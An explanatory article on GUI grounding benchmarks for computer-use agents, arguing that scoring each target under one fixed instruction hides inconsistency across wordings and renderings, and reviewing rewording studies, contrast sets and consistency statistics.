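# GUI grounding benchmarks with one fixed instruction per target, and what they miss about the reliability of computer-use agents

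## What GUI grounding benchmarks measure and how they score it

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software by reading the screen and issuing clicks, keystrokes and scrolls. Before it can click, it has to find the element that an instruction such as "open the filter" refers to in a screenshot and give its coordinates. Researchers call this step GUI (graphical user interface) grounding. They measure it with screenshots, short written instructions and marked targets, and the best models now score above 90% on some of the best-known benchmarks. The standard benchmarks are fixed-instruction benchmarks, which test each target once, with one screenshot and one wording. A high score on them does not establish that an agent will click reliably in ordinary use. A growing number of experiments address this question by changing the wording, the way of describing the target's position,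 or the screen itself.

### Where grounding sits in an agent's step

*GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop. At each step, the model receives the user's goal, a record of earlier screens and actions, and a new screenshot. It outputs one action with its arguments, such as click(x, y), type(text) or scroll(direction). The screen changes in response, and the loop repeats until the agent reaches the goal or the step limit. A goal such as buying a textbook on Amazon takes many steps, whereas an instruction such as "click the confirm button" takes one.

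In each step that ends in a click, an agent does two jobs. It first derives a sub-instruction from the overall goal, such as "click the filter button", and then maps that sub-instruction and the current screenshot to an executable action with coordinates. The second job is grounding. *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (Xie, Deng and colleagues, 2025) formally separates the two. Some agents split the jobs between two models, a planner that decides the next step and words it, and an executor that finds where to click. Xie and colleagues built one with GPT-4o as the planner and their own model, JEDI, as the executor. Other agents use a single model for both jobs and may never put the sub-instruction into words.

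*Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) notes that a single local error can put the interface in an incorrect state and compromise later decisions. The report lists six recurring error patterns in its developers' agent, and the first is clicking a nearby element that resembles the right one.

### One item and its score

A grounding benchmark supplies the sub-instruction, so the model doesn't have to plan. One item in ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of professional software, pairs the instruction "delete file or folder" with a screenshot of a File Explorer window in front of the code editor VS Code. An annotator has drawn a tight rectangle around the correct control. The model returns a point without seeing the rectangle.

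Suppose the rectangle runs from 1210 to 1242 pixels across and from 96 to 128 pixels down (numbers chosen for illustration). A prediction of (1236, 104) falls inside and counts as a hit, while (1236, 131) is three pixels too low and counts as a miss. A click in the wrong window is also a miss, and one of the methods tested on this item made that error by choosing the file tab in VS Code.

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *SeeClick*, used this rule for the first ScreenSpot benchmark and called the result click accuracy. A more descriptive name is point-in-box accuracy. For N items, with predicted point (x̂, ŷ) and annotated box from (x₁, y₁) to (x₂, y₂),

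$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\,x_{1,i} \le \hat{x}_i \le x_{2,i} \ \text{ and }\ y_{1,i} \le \hat{y}_i \le y_{2,i}\,\right]$$

where the bracket contributes 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. If a model returns a box, evaluators usually take its centre as the point.

The rule is cheap and needs no human judge. It also throws information away, because a near miss and a click on an unrelated control both score zero. Cheng and colleagues had to measure distances separately to learn that most of their model's wrong clicks landed close to the target, which suggested that the model recognised the element and lacked precision. (The rule has errors of its own, too: audits have found correct clicks that it marks wrong.)

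### From ScreenSpot to OSWorld-G

ScreenSpot, which Cheng and colleagues released in 2024, has 1,272 instructions on a little over 600 screenshots from iOS, Android, macOS, Windows and the web. Earlier grounding research had relied heavily on one Android dataset from 2017, so this range of platforms was new. ScreenSpot also newly included a large share of icons and widgets, which were much harder for models to locate than text. Four graduate students in computer science took screenshots during routine use, drew boxes around elements that people often click, and then wrote an English command for each box. They already knew the target when they wrote the command, so they had little reason to describe it in any but the most obvious way.

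ScreenSpot-v2, introduced in *OS-ATLAS* (2024), is a corrected version of ScreenSpot. *OS-ATLAS* reports that the original had misspelled instructions, instructions for elements missing from the screenshot, questions with several valid answers and misplaced bounding boxes. It reports changes to 63 of the 436 web items, 28 of the 334 desktop items and 53 of the 502 mobile items, about 11% overall. The total stayed at 1,272.

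*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) uses smaller targets than ScreenSpot. The average target covers 0.07% of the screenshot, compared with 2.01% in ScreenSpot. On a 1920 × 1080 display, those areas equal squares about 38 and 204 pixels wide. The benchmark has 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot, from 23 applications on three operating systems. People with at least five years' experience with an application captured their screens while working and wrote the instructions on the spot. At least two annotators then reviewed each item and removed ambiguity, so that every instruction has exactly one target.

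Xie and colleagues object that ScreenSpot-Pro's extreme resolutions are rare in ordinary computing and make the benchmark artificially hard. The objection has some force, because Li and colleagues turned off monitor scaling and captured both screens of dual-monitor setups for the benchmark. The tasks themselves, however, came from real work.

Xie and colleagues built OSWorld-G to be hard in other ways. They took ordinary 720p and 1080p screenshots from earlier agents' runs on OSWorld, a benchmark of whole tasks. Each of the 564 items took about half an hour of human work. Some items require knowledge of the layout ("Close the top notification bar"), and others require placing the cursor between two characters. Another 54 ask for something that is not on the screen, such as a Firefox icon that does not exist, so the model should decline. Most of the models they tested never declined. JEDI,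 which was trained on more than 2.6 million examples of mismatched instructions, declined on 7.4% of these items.

Each successor therefore makes the test harder or cleaner but still tests each target only once. There are two partial exceptions. Li and colleagues translated every ScreenSpot-Pro instruction into Chinese and scored the translations separately. The best model's score fell from 18.9% to 16.8%, and UGround-7B's fell by about half, to 7.7%. Xie and colleagues rewrote every OSWorld-G instruction so that a person who had never used the software could follow it. For example, "Open the filter function for search settings" became an instruction to click the button with a funnel icon to the right of the "search settings" bar.

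Scores generally rose with the rewritten instructions. *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores on both versions for three leading models, which gained 5.8, 6.3 and 7.0 points on the same screens and targets. These gains are sizeable, but they don't cleanly measure sensitivity to wording, because the rewritten instructions also supply knowledge that models needed to follow the originals. Developers also publish a separate average for each version, which doesn't show how many targets went from miss to hit and how many went from hit to miss.

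### Direct and relational instructions

The funnel example identifies the target differently from its original. A direct instruction names the target by its text or type, as in "click the Submit button". A relational instruction gives the target's position relative to another element, called the anchor. In "click the button above Email", the anchor is Email.

Both instructions can refer to the same rectangle. A model that can read the screen may follow the direct instruction only by matching the word "Submit". To follow the relational one, it has to find the anchor, find the buttons that the phrase could mean, and work out which of them is above the anchor. A model could therefore be excellent at direct instructions and poor at relational ones.

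Benchmark instructions tend to identify the target without requiring the model to find another element first. *GUI-Actor* (2025) says that instructions in the ScreenSpot family typically give the target's content or function, such as "the new project button" or "switch to weekly view in the calendar". On OSWorld-G, Xie and colleagues found that models generally did best where text matching was enough. UI-TARS-72B, a strong specialist model at the time, scored 69.4% on those items and 62.9% on items that tested layout. But the two groups contain different targets, so the gap may come from the targets as much as from the instructions.

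### Where scores stand in late 2026

Recent models score close to the maximum on ScreenSpot-v2, while SeeClick, a 2024 model, scores 55.1%. *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) lists 93.0% for Qwen3-VL-32B, 95.3% for UI-Venus-72B and 96.5% for MAI-UI-32B. Two months later, the largest UI-Venus-1.5 model reached 96.2%. The difference between that model and MAI-UI-32B is about four instructions out of 1,272.

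Scores on ScreenSpot-Pro have risen more. When Li and colleagues introduced it, the best model, OS-Atlas-7B, scored 18.9%, and GPT-4o scored 0.8%. *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) gives 74.1% for its own 27B model and 76.6% for Qwen-UI-Agent-27B. General-purpose frontier models score higher still. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 92.7% for the new model and 87.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

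These figures come from different set-ups, which greatly affect scores on this benchmark. The targets are so small that a model does much better if it can crop the screenshot and look again. In 2025, Li and colleagues raised OS-Atlas-7B's score from 18.9% to 48.1% without further training by using a search procedure in which GPT-4o proposed regions to crop. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) reports that three newer models gained 13.9 to 25.2 points by inspecting parts of the screen, compared with a single view. *MHVF* (2026), a paper on a related search method, collects more such results from the literature.

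| Model | How it saw the screen | ScreenSpot-Pro | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-7B | Whole screenshot | 18.9% | Li and colleagues |
| OS-Atlas-7B | Cropping search guided by GPT-4o | 48.1% | Li and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL | Single view | 54.8% | *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* |
| Qwen3-VL | Inspection of sub-regions | 68.7% | *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | Zoom-in | 80.1% | *MHVF* |
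| GPT-5.5 | Coarse-to-fine cropping | 87.9% | *MHVF* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | "No tools" | 76.9% | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5 | "No tools" | 87.3% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | "No tools" | 92.7% | OpenAI |

GPT-5.5 with cropping scores 11 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol without tools, so a ranking that mixed the two conditions would be misleading. OpenAI also reports the maximum over all effort settings, whereas the official *ScreenSpot-Pro Leaderboard* uses greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token. These differences don't cast doubt on the trend, because even the "no tools" results are four to five times the best single-view score of early 2025.

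Results are less even on finer targets. *PointerBench* (Sacco, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on 1,500 items, 500 each from spreadsheets, text documents and 100 professional applications, all at 1024 × 768. Claude Fable 5 averaged 83.2%, Claude Opus 5 81.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol 77.7%. All three exceeded 97% in spreadsheets. In text, where the target may be one character or the gap between two words, they scored 69.6%, 63.2% and 53.4% respectively. The main results table does not include GPT-6 Astra, the current ScreenSpot-Pro leader, so its accuracy on text remains an open question.

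Specialist models drop much further. UI-Venus-2-9B scores 73.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro and 73.6% on the professional applications in PointerBench, but only 25.8% on PointerBench's text items. Part of that drop is a scoring artefact, because 134 of the text items ask for a box and a model that returns only points gets zero on them. Without those items its score would be about 35%, which is still low. In the spreadsheets, the same model finds 89 to 100% of ordinary cells and headers, but only 3.0% of targets specified by a relative offset, which is similar to a relational instruction. The targets differ between those groups, so this comparison is only suggestive.

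A model's score on PointerBench can also depend on whether it gives coordinates in the requested format. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 3.1% because it mostly gave coordinates on a scale of 0 to 1000 when the prompt asked for pixels. After Sacco and colleagues converted its answers, it scored 78.1%.

### How people read the scores

Developers and journalists usually treat these scores as evidence of general ability, not just as results on 1,272 or 1,581 particular clicks. *GUI-Actor* treats performance on ScreenSpot-Pro as "a practical estimate of generalization". *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* infers "robust grounding capability" from scores on the rewritten version of OSWorld-G. OpenAI lists the 92.7% among the results for what it calls "the world's best computer use model", and TechRadar called the figure "impressive" in an article about the model's value to businesses.

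Two results support the view that an agent needs good grounding. Cheng and colleagues found that better grounding went with better performance on three sets of agent tasks, and Xie and colleagues raised GPT-4o's success rate on OSWorld from 5% to as much as 27% by having JEDI locate the targets. People often go further when they read the benchmark scores, and assume that a model that finds nine targets in ten, each under one wording on one screenshot, will find them at about the same rate when a planner words the step differently or the page looks different.

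## What one instruction per target can and cannot show about reliability

A model that scores 90% on a fixed-instruction benchmark may still be unreliable in two ways. Its average success in use may be lower because the instructions and screens are harder than those in the benchmark. Or its average may still be 90% while its results on any one target vary, so that it finds the Submit button under one wording and misses it under another. A fixed-instruction score is a reasonable estimate of average success if the tested cases are typical of use, but even then it doesn't show whether the model is consistent across wordings of the same instruction.

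### Average success

Call one target e. In use, an agent meets e under many instructions, because planners word their steps differently. It also meets e under many renderings, where a rendering is one way of drawing the same page, with a given zoom, font size, style and window arrangement. Let p(e) be the chance that the model hits e when the instruction and the rendering come from that everyday mix. Average success over N targets is then

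$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{e} p(e)$$

p(e) can be between 0 and 1 even if the model has no randomness. Under greedy decoding, the same screenshot and instruction should always produce the same click, but p(e) is still 0.7 if the model hits e in 70% of the situations where e is the target.

A benchmark uses one instruction i₀ and one rendering r₀ for each target. Let h(e, i, r) equal 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. The benchmark score F then differs from average success by

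$$F - P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{e}\left[\,h(e, i_0, r_0) - p(e)\,\right]$$

This difference would average out to zero if benchmark builders drew i₀ and r₀ at random from the everyday mix, but they don't. ScreenSpot's annotators, for example, wrote each command with the target already in view. A non-random choice makes the score overstate average success only if the chosen cases are easier than those in everyday use.

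Suppose that 80% of instructions in use are direct and 20% are relational, and that a model hits 92% of targets with direct instructions and 60% with relational ones (all invented figures). Its average success rate is 0.8 × 92% + 0.2 × 60% = 85.6%. A benchmark with only direct instructions gives 92%, which is 6.4 points too high. The overstatement equals the share of relational instructions times the gap in accuracy, so it would fall to about 0.6 points if only 2% of instructions were relational.

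Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Perturbed*, measured gaps of 27 to 56 points between direct and relational instructions, and they conclude that standard scores do not reflect reliability in deployment. But their measurements don't show how often planners and users give relational instructions, and without knowing that, nobody can work out how much a given score overstates reliability.

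A benchmark score can also understate an agent's accuracy. Models scored higher on OSWorld-G when its instructions were rewritten to be more explicit, so the original score would probably be too low for an agent whose planner words its steps that explicitly.

Defenders of the standard benchmarks can reply that a large fixed test is still a fair estimate for its own kind of item, and they would be right. At 90% accuracy, 1,272 independent items give a 95% margin of error of about 1.6 points. That is narrow enough to conclude that a model hits direct instructions on ordinary screenshots about nine times in ten. (It is less adequate for ranking models. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) looked at 29 grounding papers and found a median gap of 1.15 points between a new model and the strongest earlier one of its size. None of the 29 reported run-to-run variation on ScreenSpot-v2.)

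Results from language models give the reply some further support. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded questions from four benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics and put them to 13 models. Average accuracy across the wordings was usually within 5 points of accuracy on the original wording, and never more than 7.3 points away. But the original wording was a little easier on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, where the average across wordings was lower for all 13 models, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the average was slightly higher for five of the models.

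The reply doesn't extend to other kinds of item, however. Adding more items of the same kind shrinks the random error in F but doesn't change the systematic part of F − P. For example, ten thousand more direct instructions would give a very precise estimate for direct instructions but no evidence about relational ones. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about language datasets, that new data collected by the old procedure will have similar biases.

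### Consistency

Even if the tested cases are perfectly typical, two models that fail in different ways could both score about 90% on a fixed-instruction benchmark. Model X could always hit 90% of targets and never hit the other 10%, while Model Y hits each target 90% of the time.

If an evaluator tests every target under four wordings, the two models come apart. The all-correct rate is the share of targets that a model hits under every one of several instructions, and the any-correct rate is the share that it hits under at least one. If the outcomes for a given target are independent, the expected rates over k wordings are

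$$\text{all-correct}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_e p(e)^k \qquad\qquad \text{any-correct}_k = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_e \left(1-p(e)\right)^k$$

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-instruction score | 90% | 90% |
| All-correct rate, four wordings | 90% | 65.6% |
| Any-correct rate, four wordings | 90% | 99.99% |

These two models are the extremes for a 90% average. With independent wordings, the all-correct rate always lies between Pᵏ and P. A typical-case score close to 100% therefore leaves little room for inconsistency. At 99%, the all-correct rate over four wordings must be at least 96%. At 90%, the range is 24 points wide, and the score doesn't show where in that range a model falls.

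The reason is that a single hit or miss per target mixes two sources of variation. The variance of one outcome splits into

$$P(1-P) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\left[p(e)\right]}_{\text{between targets}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_e p(e)\left(1-p(e)\right)}_{\text{within targets}}$$

The total variance is 0.09 for both X and Y. All of X's variance is between targets, because it always succeeds on some and always fails on others, while all of Y's is within targets. An evaluator with one outcome per target can estimate only the total. Separating the two parts requires at least two outcomes for the same target.

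Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) apply the same split to agents that carry out long professional tasks in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, treating variance between tasks as signal and the rest as noise. When they ran five agent configurations five times on each of 108 tasks, between 18% and 46% of the tasks shifted between pass, partial and fail. The repeated runs differed only by chance, so these figures are evidence of instability that a one-run score hides, but not of sensitivity to wording.

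Whether the difference between X and Y matters to a user depends on the work. If each workflow takes five clicks on different targets and any miss ruins the result, X completes about 59% of workflows every day and never completes the others, so one trial of each shows which ones work. With Y, every workflow succeeds about 59% of the time and has a 2.5% chance of succeeding seven days in a row. However, if something alerts Y to a miss, it can usually recover by trying a different wording, which never helps X.

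### Flip rate, net change and pair consistency

Many grounding experiments use matched pairs, in which the same target appears under two conditions that differ in one controlled respect, such as the wording of the instruction. Here is an invented example with 400 pairs.

| | Hit with new wording | Miss with new wording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit with original wording | 320 | 40 | 360 |
| Miss with original wording | 30 | 10 | 40 |
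| Total | 350 | 50 | 400 |

Let b be the number of pairs in which a hit becomes a miss (40), c the number in which a miss becomes a hit (30), and n the total number of pairs. The flip rate is the share of pairs whose result changes, (b + c)/n, or 17.5%. The net change in accuracy between the conditions is (b − c)/n, a fall of 2.5 points from 90% to 87.5%.

McNemar's test checks whether a net change is larger than chance would explain. It ignores the 330 pairs whose outcome stayed the same. If the new wording made targets neither harder nor easier on average, each of the 70 changed pairs would be equally likely to go in either direction, like 70 tosses of a fair coin. With the usual correction for small counts, the test statistic is

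$$\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(10-1)^2}{70} \approx 1.16$$

The threshold at the 5% level is 3.84, so the change is not significant (p ≈ 0.28). A split of 44 to 26 would have been significant. Wang and colleagues use this version of the test, and switch to an exact binomial calculation when fewer than 25 pairs change.

"No significant change" describes the average, and it is easy to misread as "the wording made no difference". In the invented case, more than one target in six changed its outcome. Real results can be similar. When Wang and colleagues restyled web pages, 698 of 4,680 predictions (14.9%) flipped, 378 for the worse and 320 for the better, so accuracy fell by just over one point.

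If a model samples its outputs at random, running the same item twice will also produce flips, so the flip rate needs a baseline from repeated runs. For two independent draws from the everyday mix, the expected flip rate is twice the within-target variance, or 0% for X and 18% for Y.

Pair consistency is the all-correct rate for two conditions. In the invented case it is 320/400, or 80%. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, work out what accuracy implies about it. If a model gets a answers right out of 2n, the number of fully correct pairs lies between

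$$\max(0,\; a-n) \quad\text{and}\quad \left\lfloor \frac{a}{2} \right\rfloor$$

The lower limit holds because each wrong answer can spoil at most one pair, and the upper limit because each correct pair requires two right answers. With 710 right answers out of 800, the invented model must have between 310 and 355 correct pairs. The range is this narrow because a is high and counts answers under both conditions. A fixed-instruction benchmark measures accuracy under only one condition, and if we know only the 90% on the original wording, pair consistency could be anything from 0% to 90%.

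Johnson and Marasović also propose a measure called relative consistency, which is the probability that an equally accurate model, with its right answers scattered at random over the items, would be no more consistent on pairs. In their example with 100 pairs, a model with 65% accuracy and 45% consistency has a relative consistency of 93%, while a model with 75% accuracy and 55% consistency has only 37%. The second model is the better one to use, but it is less consistent than chance would predict for its accuracy. The calculation assumes that all items are equally difficult, which they acknowledge is untrue in practice, so a high value may partly reflect differences in difficulty between pairs.

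### How much inconsistency an average can hide

Faghih and colleagues measured this in language models and found large effects. They used deterministic decoding, so any change in the answer came from the wording. GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% on the original GSM8K questions, but 15% of the questions produced conflicting results across wordings, so it can't have answered more than 85% correctly under every wording. The smaller model Qwen-3 1.7B is a more extreme case. On TruthfulQA, its majority-vote accuracy across wordings exactly equalled its accuracy on the original wording, yet the majority result (correct, incorrect or not attempted) differed from the original result for 23% of the questions.

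Some of this may come from paraphrases that changed the instruction's meaning. But when people checked about 1,250 pairs, they agreed in 92 to 98% of cases that both versions meant the same thing. The remaining 2 to 8% seems too small to explain the larger figures.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, found a similar pattern in the strongest current models. Their benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four closely related prompts and do not test GUI use. The top five models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related prompts, the average fell to 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%.

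The same five models scored 100% on the lenient version of the measure, which requires only one success per family, so in this respect they resemble Y more than X. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models tested. That gives some reason to expect similar behaviour in grounding, which also depends on reading an image, although the exam doesn't test finding a point to click. The exam also probably overstates the size of the gap, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. This filter left out the easy questions that every model reliably answers.

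### Shortcuts that a fixed test cannot detect

How a model finds a GUI target determines which changes will make it fail. It can click the right place without identifying what the instruction refers to. It may have learned that search boxes sit near the top of the page and click there. It may match words in the instruction to text on the screen and click that text. Or it may pick the most salient candidate, such as the one large coloured button.

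These shortcuts often give the right answer, and a position that a model has learned from a million pages is useful evidence of where a target is. But when a model clicks inside the box, a test with one wording and one rendering cannot show whether it used a shortcut or understood the instruction. Wang and colleagues describe a text-matching error in which the model clicks the label "First Name" instead of the input field below it.

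This problem appeared earlier in research on photographs. In referring-expression recognition, a model receives a photo and a phrase such as "the blue bike behind the red car" and must pick out the object. In *Visual Referring Expression Recognition*, Cirik, Morency and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2018) trained and tested a leading model on the images without the phrases, with the candidate objects already outlined. It chose the right object 41.1% of the time, compared with 20.4% for random guessing and 70.5% for the full model. The right object was among its first two choices in 73.1% of cases.

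This was largely because the dataset's builders had marked an object as a target only if the photo contained several objects of the same type, so a model could rule out a lone backpack or bench without reading the phrase. In a second experiment, Cirik and colleagues shuffled the words of each phrase, and two leading models lost only 3.0 and 5.4 points. Because the models were retrained on the altered phrases, these results show how well a model can do on the dataset without the original phrases, but they are weaker evidence about how the original models worked.

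In *Words aren't enough, their order matters*, Akula, Gella and colleagues (2020) showed people phrases from the same dataset with the words shuffled, and people still found the target in 83.7% of the test items. Most of the test therefore did not require understanding word order. The researchers then had people rewrite the remaining items so that nearly the same words pointed to a different object. The model MattNet scored 81.0% on the easy items, which people had solved from shuffled words, and 54.6% on the rewritten ones. The strongest model, ViLBERT, fell from 85.9% to 70.9%. People scored 98% on a sample of the easy items and 96% on a sample of the rewritten ones, so the rewritten items were still clear to people.

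Removing the instruction would probably lower accuracy much more on GUI screenshots than on these photos. A random guess among the outlined objects in a photo was right about one time in five, whereas a professional application may show hundreds of controls, and a model that ignored the instruction would rarely hit the right one. Shortcuts that use part of the instruction, such as text matching, are the more serious worry. Because ScreenSpot-Pro has only one instruction per screenshot, it also cannot show whether a different instruction would move the click.

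Gardner and colleagues turned such checks into a general method. They asked dataset builders to make small edits to existing test items that usually change the right answer. They called each resulting group a contrast set, and counted a model as consistent on a set only if it got every item right. On NLVR2, where a model judges whether a sentence about two photos is true, the model LXMERT scored 76.4% on the original test and 61.1% on the edited items. It got every item right in only 30.1% of the sets. Gardner and colleagues also compared people's scores on original and edited items in four datasets. The scores were about the same in three, and 6.8 points lower on the edited items in the fourth.

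One of their results clearly shows how a shortcut affects scores. They tested a grammatical parser on pairs such as "They demanded talks with local US commanders" and "They demanded talks with great urgency", where the final phrase belongs to "talks" in the first sentence and to "demanded" in the second. The parser got both sentences right in just 17.3% of the pairs. Johnson and Marasović put its average accuracy at 55.3%. If its answers to the two sentences were independent, that accuracy would make both right about 31% of the time. The parser did worse because it tended to give the same answer to both sentences, which made it right on one and wrong on the other.

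The GUI equivalent of a contrast set is a minimal pair, which is two instructions for the same screenshot that differ in the spatial relation and so have different correct targets, such as "Click the button above Email" and "Click the button below Email". A model that finds the anchor but ignores the relation will click the same button both times. It will score 50% on the individual instructions but have a pair consistency of zero, because it never gets both instructions in a pair right.

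Minimal pairs are needed alongside rewording tests. A model that always clicked the same spot on a given screenshot, whatever the instruction, would appear perfectly stable, with a flip rate of 0%, in any experiment that reworded the instruction but kept the target. Detecting this failure requires an instruction with a different correct answer on the same screenshot.

Contrast sets also have a limit, which Gardner and colleagues call "solely negative" predictive power. A failure shows that the model lacks the ability being tested, at least near that item, but a model that passes may still lack it, because nobody can write out every variation and the model might fail on one that was left out.

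## Tests that reword the instruction and keep the screen the same

The most direct way to test consistency is to keep the screenshot and target fixed and change only the instruction. In these tests, most models handle misspellings and paraphrases of a clear instruction well. They do much worse when the instruction describes the target from another perspective, such as by its neighbours instead of its label.

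### Seventeen instructions for each target

In *Do GUI Grounders Truly Understand UI Elements?*, Jandial, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on their GUI Grounding Sensitivity Benchmark, which has about 17 different instructions for each of 100 targets on Windows screenshots. For example, the instructions for a button labelled "Pictures" include "Click the Pictures Button", "Click the Pictures icon in the Illustrations section" and "Select the icon between Table and Online Pictures".

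The researchers started with 173 screenshots from ScreenSpot and OmniAct, an earlier dataset of desktop and web tasks. A program called OmniParser drew a box around every element and read its text. GPT-4.1 then scored the elements by how easily a model might confuse them with others, for example because they look alike, sit close together or have similar functions. From the highest-scoring elements on each screen, the researchers picked the one with the largest product of visibility and box area, because GPT-4.1 often describes small elements wrongly. After GPT-4.1 removed simple screens and faulty boxes, 100 screenshots remained, with one target each.

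GPT-4.1 also wrote the instructions, using different combinations of the target's appearance and position, and then checked them in three ways. First, it used the screenshot with the target outlined to check that each instruction mentioned only visible elements and described them accurately. This check missed some loose uses of words like "next to" and "between", so a second check applied strict definitions, under which "next" means immediately adjacent. The third check looked for other elements that the instruction could mean.

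Instructions that relied only on relative position often failed to single out the target. The researchers tested those again on a crop around the target and added visual details to the ones that still failed. After a final manual review, they had 1,712 instructions.

These choices affect the miss rates in both directions. Confusable targets are probably harder than the average button, but large, visible targets are easier, and so are positional instructions with added visual details. Nobody has measured the net effect, so the benchmark is better for comparing kinds of instruction than for estimating how often a model fails in everyday use.

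### Changes of wording and changes of perspective

The simplest measure is the out-of-box rate, which is the share of instructions for which the click misses the target's box. Jandial and colleagues also measured how far the clicks for one target scatter. For K instructions with clicks c₁ to c_K, average click c̄ and target box b, the mean distance is

$$d_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\lVert c_k-\bar{c}\rVert}{\text{diag}(b)}$$

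where diag(b) is the length of the box's diagonal. A related measure, the worst distance, uses only the click farthest from the average. Both measure consistency and not accuracy.

To test smaller changes, the researchers added spelling mistakes, synonyms and paraphrases to the instructions that described the target most clearly. The table gives the out-of-box rates for both tests, the mean distance for the varied descriptions, and the ScreenSpot-Pro scores that Jandial and colleagues collected from other papers.

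| Model | Out-of-box rate, varied descriptions | Out-of-box rate, clear instructions reworded | Mean distance, varied descriptions | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 13.5% | 3.0% | 0.32 | 36.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 20.6% | 2.5% | 0.30 | 61.6% |
| UGround-V1-7B | 22.6% | 1.3% | 0.32 | 31.1% |
| InfiGUI-R1-3B | 26.5% | 2.4% | 0.39 | 35.7% |
| UI-R1-E-3B | 26.8% | 2.3% | 0.42 | 33.5% |
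| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 28.4% | 2.7% | 0.51 | 47.6% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 30.0% | 1.3% | 0.46 | 18.9% |
| UGround-V1-2B | 39.5% | 3.1% | 0.62 | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.2% | 4.8% | 0.45 | 27.6% |
| ShowUI-2B | 47.2% | 6.6% | 0.64 | 7.7% |
| Jedi-3B | 76.2% | 14.0% | 0.92 | 36.1% |
| Jedi-7B | 77.4% | 7.6% | 1.04 | 39.5% |

Every model missed far more often with the varied descriptions. Operator (OpenAI's early-2025 computer-use agent) missed about 5 times as often, and OS-Atlas-7B about 23 times as often. Jandial and colleagues do not state their decoding settings, so some of the variation may be random, but randomness would affect both tests and can't plausibly explain such a large difference.

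However, the contrast doesn't show that wording is harmless in general, because the researchers reworded only instructions that they expected models to follow confidently. A misspelling might do more damage in "Select the icon between Table and Online Pictures" than in "Click the Pictures Button", but we can't tell from this experiment.

Jedi-7B missed 77.4% of the time with varied descriptions but 7.6% with reworded clear ones. Jandial and colleagues don't explain the gap. A mistake in reading the model's coordinates would presumably have ruined both tests, so the failure seems to depend on the instructions. All 12 models date from 2024 or 2025, and the rates may be quite different for current frontier models.

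A further analysis sorted instructions by specificity. The most specific combined distinctive visual features with a position, the middle level used vaguer versions of both, and the least specific gave only a position. Out-of-box rates rose as specificity fell, which suggests that models depend heavily on visual details in the instruction. But the least specific instructions both give less information and require the model to work out a spatial relation. Wang and colleagues test the use of spatial relations more directly, with paired direct and relational instructions.

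### Do standard scores predict these results?

Jandial and colleagues' table supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that performance on existing benchmarks doesn't reflect models' true ability. The rank correlation between the 12 models' ScreenSpot-Pro scores and their out-of-box rates is only about 0.3, where 1 would mean the same order from best to worst. But the two Jedi models cause most of the disagreement. Among the other ten, the correlation is about 0.77, so models with better ScreenSpot-Pro scores did tend to miss less often on varied descriptions.

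The table's ScreenSpot-Pro score of 61.6% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B also looks wrong. *BiGrounder*, by Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), gives 49.6%, and the conference slides for *UI-Ins*, by Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), give 41.8%. The 61.6% figure may belong to a larger model in the same family. The error matters little here, because even with 41.8% the correlations only fall to about 0.27 and 0.72, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B still beats Operator on ScreenSpot-Pro while missing more of the varied descriptions.

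### Searching for instructions that fail

Jandial and colleagues also built an automated search, the GUI Grounding Diagnosis Agent, that looks for a valid instruction on which a given model fails. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4.1 writes a starting set of instructions for a target, and the model under test tries them.
2. GPT-4.1 studies the instructions that succeeded, explains what made them easy, and plans harder ones. The plan may use lookalike elements, misleading nearby text or tricky spatial phrasing.
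3. GPT-4.1 writes new instructions from the plan, and the search keeps those that make the model miss. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until there are five failures or ten rounds have passed.
4. GPT-4.1 compares the surviving instructions with one another, discards any that seem incorrect, and selects the one that fits the fewest other elements.

The researchers ran the search on 50 screenshots against two models, UGround-V1-7B and ShowUI-2B, then checked the selected instructions by hand and found that up to 84% were correct. The published percentages are consistent with 32 correct instructions out of 39 for UGround-V1-7B and 36 out of 43 for ShowUI-2B. Without the final selection step, the share of correct instructions fell from 82.1% to 62.0%.

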